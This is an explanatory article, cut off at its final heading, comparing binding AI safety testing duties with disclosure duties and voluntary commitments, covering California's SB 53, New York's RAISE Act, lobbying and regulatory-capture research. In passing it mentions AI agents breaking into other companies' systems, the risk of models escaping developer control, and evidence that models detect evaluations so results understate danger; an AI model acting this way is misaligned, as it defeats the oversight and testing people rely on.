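# Are binding AI safety testing requirements diluted into disclosure duties or nonbinding recommendations?

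## Testing duties, disclosure duties and recommendations: how they differ

Frontier AI regulation is the branch of technology law that covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. It took shape in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It mainly addresses the severe harm that could result if a model were to help someone make a biological weapon, break into vital computer systems, or escape its developer's control. Several governments proposed making developers test their models for such dangers. Many of those proposals became laws that require developers to publish what they do, and others became official advice. People often read the same texts and disagree about whether safety law has lost its substance or is a sensible starting point, so it helps to have a way of stating exactly what a rule requires.

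### What developers test, and how

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Most statutes instead use a threshold that is easier to measure, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also has over $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union applies its heaviest duties above 10²⁵ operations and lets its AI Office extend them to models below that threshold.

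Sources disagree on how many models exceed the American threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a think-tank explainer, put the threshold far above every existing model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted three models above it as of May 2026 and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The CSIS count is better supported because it rests on estimates by the research group Epoch AI and names the three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5).

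A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation for biological weapons risk goes roughly as follows. Testers first describe the harm, including who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and which steps would normally stop them. Testers can't ask a volunteer to make a pathogen, so they choose safer tasks that stand in for those steps, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. They run the model on these tasks, often with its refusals switched off so that they can measure what it can do, including things it would normally refuse. They may compare its answers with those of experts, or compare people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet. Next, they do adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from the version that the public will get. Finally, somebody has to decide whether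 the result is acceptable.

The developer, an outside body or the state can make each of those choices (the attacker, the tasks, the comparison, the limit).

A frontier AI framework is a large frontier developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The newer state laws generally define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model card covers one model and usually includes test results. Both documents were voluntary when the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) described them, and companies were inconsistent about what they put in model cards and whether they published them at all.

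### The kinds of rule

A testing duty legally requires a developer to evaluate a model for specified risks. A disclosure duty legally requires a developer to publish or report what it does, but leaves the choice of what to do largely to the developer. A voluntary commitment is a promise or recommendation that no authority can enforce as law.

A spending duty, a more recent idea, legally requires developers to devote a set share of money, staff or computing power to safety research. California State Senator Josh Becker announced such a bill, the Frontier AI Safety Act, in October 2026. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), it would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification. Such a duty sets the resources that go into safety research,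 so a company could meet it in full and still release a model that nobody had tested for anything specific.

Independent audits and pre-deployment reviews are easy to confuse with testing duties. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires, which it may be able to do from records without running new tests. In a pre-deployment review, which can be optional or compulsory, a government or an approved body examines the model before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14409, provides for optional review. It directs agencies to build a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, a House bill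 of November 2026, would compel developers to give the National Security Agency access before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the bill, a developer could still go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.

A rule is diluted when a change removes or weakens the act it requires, the standard for that act, the outside check on it or the penalty for not doing it. A diluted rule may still be better than the original, for example if the original required a test that nobody knew how to run.

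### Six questions, and one clause in four versions

Rules can be compared on six points: who must act, what they must do, what event they must do it before, what standard applies, who checks compliance, and what the consequences are.

Suppose a legislature is worried that models will help amateurs make biological weapons. It could adopt any of these four clauses, all of them invented:

- Testing duty: "Before it releases a frontier model, a large frontier developer shall measure, by the Safety Office's method, how far the model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. A laboratory approved by the Office shall repeat the measurement. The developer shall not release a model that exceeds the Office's limit."
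- Duty to publish and follow a plan: "Before it releases a frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish, and shall then follow, a plan for assessing and limiting the risk that its models help a person make a biological weapon."
- Duty to publish only: "When it releases a frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish an accurate account of any tests it ran for help with biological weapons."
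- Recommendation: "Large frontier developers should test their models for help with biological weapons before release."

Assume a fine for breach wherever the clause contains the word "shall".

| Question | Testing duty | Publish and follow a plan | Publish only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
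| What must they do? | Run the prescribed test | Write a plan, publish it, keep to it | Describe any tests they ran | Nothing; the text advises testing |
| Before what event? | Release | Release, for the plan; the plan sets the time of any test | At release | Release, as advice |
| By what standard? | The Office's method and limit | The developer's own plan | Accuracy of the account | The developer's choice |
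| Checked by whom? | An approved laboratory | The regulator, against the plan | The regulator and any reader | Nobody |
| With what consequence? | No release; a fine | A fine for having no plan or departing from it | A fine for a missing or false account | None in law |

A developer that runs no biological tests breaks the testing duty. It can still comply with the duty to publish and follow a plan if the plan relies on something else, such as filters on the model's answers. The publish-only clause is less clear, because "any tests" leaves open whether a developer that ran none must say so, though a short addition to the clause would settle this.

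If a developer's model does badly on the test, only the testing duty itself blocks the release. A plan blocks it only if the developer included a stopping rule. Under the publish-only clause, the company can release the model and publish the bad result at the same time, and any pressure has to come from customers, journalists or courts.

Small edits can matter as much as the choice among the four. Removing the requirement to use an approved laboratory lets the developer assess its own model. If the limit is removed, the developer must still measure the danger but may release the model whatever the result. Both edits leave the words "shall measure" in place. A duty to publish and follow a plan can also become stricter. If the statute requires every plan to include an outside biological test, the duty differs little from a testing duty.

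Voluntary texts can also be quite exact. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which includes internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments specify an act, a date and a checker, which is more than some statutes do, but the answer to the sixth question is still "none in law".

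### Management-based regulation

Most frontier AI laws most closely resemble the duty to publish and follow a plan, and scholars of regulation had described this kind of duty long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divided a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorted rules by the stage at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, performance-based rules prescribe results, and management-based rules require the firm to plan towards a public goal. Under management-based rules, the firm decides what the plan contains, within general criteria for identifying hazards, reducing them and correcting failures.

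Meat safety is one of the main examples. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each processor to chart its production, identify the hazards at every stage and pick the points where it can control them. The processor must then set a limit for each point, monitor those limits and keep records. It chooses the limits and methods itself, without advance approval. But inspectors may read the plan and all the records and take their own samples, and they can find a violation if the plan is inadequate or if contaminated food leaves the plant.

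Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this approach can work well when firms differ a great deal and the regulator has trouble monitoring results. Frontier AI meets the second condition, since a regulator cannot measure catastrophes that have not happened. It less clearly meets the first, because a handful of companies train broadly similar models. The approach places decisions with the people who know most about the risk, but it leaves unclear what counts as good management. Coglianese and Nash were less enthusiastic in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, where they judged the results unlikely to be reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

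Coglianese and Lazer classified disclosure rules by their purpose. If a government wants an informed public, disclosure is itself the goal. If it wants managers to notice what their firm is doing and change it, a disclosure rule is an elementary form of management-based regulation. Much of the argument over AI disclosure is about whether publication has that effect on managers.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, follows the pattern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's logic as having companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the claims. A meat inspector who can take a sample does not have to rely on the processor's paperwork, so an assessment of such a law depends largely on whether a state official can do something similar with a model.

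### The stages at which a rule can change

Legislators can add provisions to a bill in committee as well as remove them. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency requirement for the largest companies. The later bargaining, before a bill is signed, is harder for outsiders to follow. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the California law lost strength after lobbying by the technology industry. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act fell from $10 million in the bill the legislature passed to $1 million in the final law.

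A legislature may also set a broad duty and delegate the details to a regulator, a standards body or a code. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, but the people who write its voluntary Code of Practice decide much of what that duty involves. CSIS notes that the Act's wording is broad and that the code supplies the specific measures.

A late starting date can delay a rule's effect without changing its wording. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The independent audits in Illinois SB 315 begin only in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new requirements.

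Enforcement can make a rule more or less binding than its text suggests. Large developers must register with New York State by 1 January 2027, but a state spokesperson would not explain how the authorities would act against a company that failed to, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The federal testing framework is formally voluntary, and the White House finalized it in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) nonetheless calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and Hashim and colleagues largely agree.

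Finally, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal "floor" leaves stricter state laws in place, while a "ceiling" overrides them. The SAFE AI Act and two rival bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would require large developers to test for serious risks but would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A single federal act could therefore create a testing duty and also remove a stricter state rule.

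A provision dropped at one stage can return later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and by June 2026 CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had all dropped SB 1047's emergency-shutdown requirement. In September Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later he published recommendations that include a state power to shut down dangerous systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also include independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the announcement carried by Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

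### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven US companies promise the White House that they will test their models before release.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the source of the 10²⁶ threshold.
- November 2023: Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the UK AI Safety Summit.
- February 2024: Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
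- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The New York legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- Summer 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.
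- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order that sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The White House recommends a federal law that would preempt state AI laws it considers cumbersome.
- June 2026: Executive Order 14409 orders a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.
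- Mid-2026: Illinois approves SB 315.
- September 2026: Newsom orders state agencies to develop new AI safety plans.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 27 October 2026: KALW reports on Becker's spending bill.
- 10 November 2026: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- 18 November 2026: Newsom publishes recommendations for state-set standards and mandatory independent testing.
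- 23 November 2026: Newsom asks for legislation within 30 days, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.
- Early December 2026: Members of Congress release the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act.
- 3 December 2026: The White House and the accord's signatories agree on dates for its first controls.

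## The case that testing duties are being weakened

Several people who think AI safety law is being weakened have written or campaigned for such laws. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, blamed pressure from large technology companies when Governor Hochul rewrote his bill in December 2025, according to Fox News. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked the following year, he asked how anyone could still think a plan from June was sufficient after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected this and other reactions on his blog thezvi, complained that the draft offered "some transparency but not much enforcement in exchange" for overriding state laws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would protect people less against catastrophe than existing law does. IAPP reported that his colleague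 Adam Billen had praised the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed, saying it acted before the harm arrived, as legislators had failed to do with social media.

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues on national security grounds that voluntary testing can't replace a government review. MeriTalk also reports his view that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do that job. Although these critics disagree about who should test, they agree that a company left to choose its own tests will choose too few, even if it has a duty to publish.

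### Why a company would test too little

Economists would call the problem an externality because the company pays for the test, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thorough evaluation for biological weapons risk costs $10 million and delays a release long enough to lose $40 million in business to a rival. The evaluation would reduce the expected damage from the model by $200 million, but the company would bear only $20 million of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. The company would skip the test because it would cost $50 million and save the company only $20 million, even though the benefit to society would far exceed the cost.

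If every rival has to run the same test, the delay no longer sends customers elsewhere, so most of the $40 million loss disappears. The company then compares $10 million with $20 million, and testing pays. This is the best argument for a testing duty over an appeal to conscience, because a company that wants to test may be unable to afford it if its rivals don't.

Under a duty to publish, the company in the example would change its mind only if the reaction of customers and investors to an untested release cost it more than $30 million. The duty can even discourage testing, because a company can avoid having to report an alarming result by not testing.

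Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* repeats remarks from Mother Jones in which Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted that anyone would address the coming risks without "robust interventions that actually change the incentives that companies face". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now promotes independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules". An August commentary in Fortune (2026) added that the developers also decide what counts as passing, and that nobody would accept this from an aircraft manufacturer or a drug company.

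The argument assumes that the company bears little of the damage, which may be less true than it was. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). A developer that fears losing a product launch has a self-interested reason to test for whatever might alarm officials, but less reason to test for dangers they haven't thought of.

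### How companies could shape the rules

Critics argue that legislatures drop useful testing duties because AI companies know more than the people regulating them and can spend more on making their case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper that is wary of hasty regulation, notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies. A company asked what it could reasonably comply with will tend to describe what it already does, and a legislator who can't check the answer may write it into the bill.

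*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of regulatory capture in American AI policy, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that companies had no hand in and good laws that they helped to write.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. The channels that came up most often were:

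| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, social events | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding some facts and promoting others | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

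Agenda-setting bears most directly on testing duties. Some of the experts worried that companies' safety policies and the voluntary commitments of 2023 were setting the agenda for regulation. One former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to codify its existing practice, because it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Something like this could turn a bill that requires tests into one that requires companies to publish the policies they already have.

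The interviews are weaker evidence about what happened. They took place before California or New York had enacted anything, the counts measure what experts considered important rather than what changed a text, and prompting people with a table makes some answers more likely. Most interviewees worried that American AI policy would be captured but did not think it already was. The majority feared rules that were too weak or no rules at all.

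This last finding is less obvious than it sounds, because in the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies favour strict rules, such as licensing, that keep new competitors out. Under that theory, captured legislators would make testing duties stricter. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought regulatory barriers to entry irrelevant in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. Capture alone therefore doesn't predict whether rules will become stricter or weaker. The critics' argument depends on the claim that frontier developers gain more from light duties than from strict ones that keep competitors out.

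Later studies have more data but don't settle the question. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. Attempts to frame the debate were among the most common, especially the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But journalists report conflict more readily than quiet agreement, and Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how far capture has gone or what causes it.

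Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for evidence that industry floods regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control of the information. This counts against one channel of industry influence, but a fairly minor one for testing duties, because state legislators don't bargain over bills through federal comments, and the private meetings that Wei's interviewees described aren't recorded in them.

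### Lobbying and election spending

Companies' reported spending on federal lobbying has risen quickly. Anthropic reported $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI reported $2.22 million, almost double, according to Fakti, which cites the Financial Times. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), drawing on the same report, lists rules for the release of new models among the main subjects of the lobbying. In the third quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

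These lobbying sums are records for Anthropic and OpenAI but ordinary for large technology companies. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million. The filings also list subjects but not positions. OpenAI's filing shows that it lobbied on security assessments of frontier models and on safety oversight, but not whether it wanted more of either.

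Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), began in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It claims to have raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), but the network has other arms, one of which does not have to name its donors. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta launched two super PACs of its own in 2025 and promised "tens of millions" for candidates in the states.

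Groups that favor stronger AI safeguards also spend money on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, which supports more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, reports that groups seeking stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on congressional races by 20 October 2026, compared with about $34 million from Leading the Future. In Bores's race for Congress, a Leading the Future committee spent $8.3 million against him and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35% to 39%.

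So it isn't true that all the money opposes regulation, as one safety campaigner told Infobae. Critics could make the subtler claim that the spending deters members of Congress from introducing bills. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, told The New Republic in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026) that his opponents wanted to show every member of Congress that regulating AI would hurt them politically. Bills that nobody introduced are hard to count, but the months after Bores's defeat don't suggest that the strategy worked very well. By early December several regulatory bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some of them bipartisan, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

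### Whether the lobbying softened the text

Critics cite New York most often. Hochul's revision of the RAISE Act removed key provisions that the industry had opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). This does not show that the industry's objections caused the removal. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, and Tran and colleagues repeat, that a match between a rule and what one group wanted does not establish capture. At least three other causes could have produced much the same text.

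One explanation is that a New York governor can demand amendments in exchange for signing a bill. Hochul does so with about one bill in seven, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes her reported threat to veto the RAISE Act or replace it entirely with California's law. This power explains how she could change the bill over its sponsors' objections, but not why she wanted lighter requirements.

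Faults in the drafting might explain why testing duties are weakened. The AI Alliance, an industry association, argued that no developer can foresee every harm its product might do, according to IAPP. A governor could accept that point on its merits and cut a duty that nobody knew how to meet. Lobbyists would then have influenced the text without capturing the governor, because the change might improve the law.

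Fear of federal override is the rival explanation that best fits the timing of Hochul's proposal. The proposal became public the same week President Trump was promising an order against state AI laws, and some people had already suggested California's law as a national standard, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. A state that copies an existing law is harder to accuse of adding to a patchwork of state laws. Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, IAPP reported.

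None of these explanations rules out lobbying. The American Prospect stresses that technology companies also lobbied in Washington for obstacles to state rules, so the federal threat was partly their work. City & State (2025) noted that AI developers had already won changes to California's law, so even a governor who copied it with no intention of helping the industry would have adopted changes the developers wanted.

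The industry plainly lost on one provision. It pushed for up to 15 days to report safety incidents, which would have brought New York closer to California, but the much shorter deadline survived, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Both lobbying and the wish to match California favored the longer period, so the sponsors must have had some bargaining power of their own. Bores had blamed corporate pressure for the rewrite, but once Hochul signed, he and his co-sponsor announced a win "despite millions in lobbying", in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Politicians have reasons to make either claim, so neither is good evidence of what moved the governor.

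Most likely, lobbying was one cause among several, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much it mattered. The successive drafts, with dates and the names of the people who proposed each change, would be better evidence. New York does not publish the details of these negotiations, which is also why critics quoted in the San Francisco Public Press account, or sympathetic to it, see them as an opening for lobbyists.

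Company support for a law is also hard to interpret. It can mean that the law requires nothing, as critics often conclude, or that the law is workable. In August 2025, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes argued that the RAISE Act was feasible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and many others had agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice (Gounardes 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*). The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave reasons for corporate support ranging from real concern for public safety to the hope of embarrassing a competitor.

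A company can easily support a duty to run a test it already runs. Its existing practice shows that the test is feasible, but also that the duty will change little at that company. The duty may still change much more at a competitor that doesn't test, and it stops the first company from quietly dropping the test when money is short or a rival is about to release. A law that only requires companies to publish their practices offers much less protection against this, because a company can usually revise what it publishes.

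## The case for requiring disclosure first

Supporters of disclosure rules can agree that companies left to themselves will test too little. Unlike the critics, they think the first law should make companies share what they know about testing frontier models. Most knowledge about how to test these models is inside the companies, and a legislature needs it to decide which tests to require.

### The California Report and "trust but verify"

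Governor Newsom asked for a study of AI policy in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest statement of the disclosure-first view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group took no position on any bill.

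The group argues that a government that acts on thin evidence may write useless rules, but one that waits for good evidence may act too late. It therefore proposes laws that produce evidence. Developers know the most about their models, but the group found that they publish little of what they know. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on their openness. On average, they scored 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce them.

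The group argues that the state should require companies to publish their safety practices and test results, then check those claims through outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports. It calls this "trust but verify". It describes transparency as "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal", meaning that publication is useful for what others can do with it.

Much of the support comes from history. Tobacco companies publicly encouraged doubt that smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The group concludes that the public needed both the companies' findings and an independent check on them. It doesn't claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies, and some people who commented on its draft thought AI developers had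 been far more cooperative.

The group cites pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes, and all three are mandates. Regulators judge pesticides on toxicity studies, California's building code sets the height of stairs, and carmakers have had to fit seat belts since 1968. These examples show where disclosure might eventually lead. They also give some support for waiting, since the building code developed through long trial and error and Volvo introduced the modern seat belt nine years before the American mandate. But the group warns that there is only a fraction of that time for AI.

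The group calls third-party assessment "essential" because developers alone can't understand such a new technology, and contractors they hire aren't fully independent. Outsiders are more numerous and varied, and have no commercial ties to protect. Yet many companies' terms of service let them ban researchers who expose flaws. The group favors legal protection for those researchers and better ways to report flaws. These measures would make outside testing easier but not compulsory.

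The approach includes outside checks, which were still undeveloped in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published that month, describes standards for outside assessment as still at an early stage, and notes that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

### Newsom's veto and Anthropic's proposal

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that this focus on large models could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed that California needed safety protocols and couldn't wait for a catastrophe to adopt them. He wanted the rules to rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading, and did not propose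 requiring disclosure first. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with Li and others on such an analysis.

In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz found Newsom's message hard to reconcile with the veto. He read the bill as mainly requiring developers to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing.

The objection to size thresholds also applies to the disclosure laws that followed, because they select developers by training computation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) offer a partial answer in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. If a threshold catches the wrong company, a duty to document gives that company some extra paperwork, whereas a limit on what it may deploy could burden it much more. This doesn't help with the small, dangerous models that a threshold misses.

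Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a disclosure law. It called for "interim steps" while industry, governments and academics worked out agreed standards and evaluation methods, which Anthropic thought could take months to years. The largest developers would publish a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, certify that they were following it, and publish a summary of their tests and results with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reported the lie.

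Anthropic noted that it and its main competitors already made similar disclosures. The proposed law would stop them from withdrawing those disclosures as models became more powerful. Each developer, though, would set the standard in its own plan and certify its own compliance. When Anthropic later explained its support for SB 53, it praised the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

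### Whether legislators can write a good test

A law that requires a test must define what counts as running it properly, or appoint someone to decide. The working group judged existing evaluation techniques to be "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. It also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a reassuring result may understate the danger. A law that copied a test from a company's 2025 model card could therefore have required the whole industry to run a misleading test.

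A legislature that doesn't know which test to require can delegate the choice to an agency, so its lack of knowledge favors disclosure only if the agency is almost as uninformed. That was plausible in California, where several people who responded to the group's draft doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI.

But a law can require developers to test their systems without specifying which test to use. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They recommend 15 measures, including compulsory risk assessments by the developer and by an independent body.

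Under such a law, a company could choose a poor method, but it would still have to do an assessment. The argument from ignorance is therefore a good argument against prescribed methods and pass marks, but a weak one against a basic duty to assess and report. Casper and colleagues add that the burden would be light for the leading developers, several of which have already promised to do risk assessments.

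### Whether published practice shows which tests work

Suppose three companies publish their tests for biological weapons risk. The first gives its model a multiple-choice exam, the second asks experts to grade the model's laboratory advice, and the third compares beginners who have the model with beginners who don't. If similar models look safe on the exam but dangerous on the other two tests, a regulator has evidence that such exams can miss the risk. It gets this evidence without requiring new tests, because the companies already had the results.

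For this to work, companies have to publish enough detail to allow a comparison, someone qualified has to make it, and there has to be a way to tell which test was right. The last condition is the hardest to meet for catastrophic risks, because there are few catastrophes to check the predictions against. The working group recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, which would probably help more with computer break-ins, which happen often, than with biological weapons, where the first informative incident could be a catastrophe.

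The best objection to requiring disclosure first is that a developer can lawfully publish a weak plan, such as one in which senior staff only discuss each model before release. Regulators would then learn much less about careless companies than about careful ones.

The working group expects that once companies publish their safety practices and outsiders verify them, companies that fall behind will attract scrutiny. The group hopes this will create a "race to the top". It also expects companies with good records to face fewer lawsuits. Both effects depend on the outside checks that the group left voluntary.

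Casper and colleagues trust companies less, partly because lawyers advise businesses not to write down dangers that a court might later see. They would require the documents and let courts compare a defendant's practices with those of its competitors. A company with an unusually weak plan would then be taking a legal risk. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025, including the EU, China and the United States, had given courts that power.

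A regulator that learns mainly from the companies also runs a risk. Even if accurate, a few hundred pages of test results for each model could amount to the flooding that Tran and colleagues looked for in public comments. The regulator would need enough staff to read the results and enough access to repeat some of the tests.

### Whether a fixed test would crowd out better ones

Few people know how to design a good evaluation. If the law requires a particular test, some of them will spend time maintaining it even after they have thought of a better one. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date "within months".

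A 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which Casper and colleagues cite, found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured general capability. A statute that set a pass mark on one of these benchmarks would have rewarded companies for building more capable models and presented those models to the public as safer.

The argument assumes that the required test displaces better work, and that the law changes more slowly than the science. The first assumption fails for a company that runs no tests, because there is nothing to displace. The second depends on who controls the testing method. The working group itself says that American regulators re-evaluate pesticides as knowledge improves, and that building codes incorporate advances in engineering. An agency could revise a test for AI models in the same way.

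If Anthropic is right about the speed of change, an agency that revised its test every year would still be behind. But a company can run an outdated test alongside newer ones. The extra test takes some money and staff time, which matters much less to a large frontier developer than to a small company. A pass mark does more harm, because it gives the company a reason to stop looking for problems once it has passed.

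### Whether a modest law leads to a stronger one
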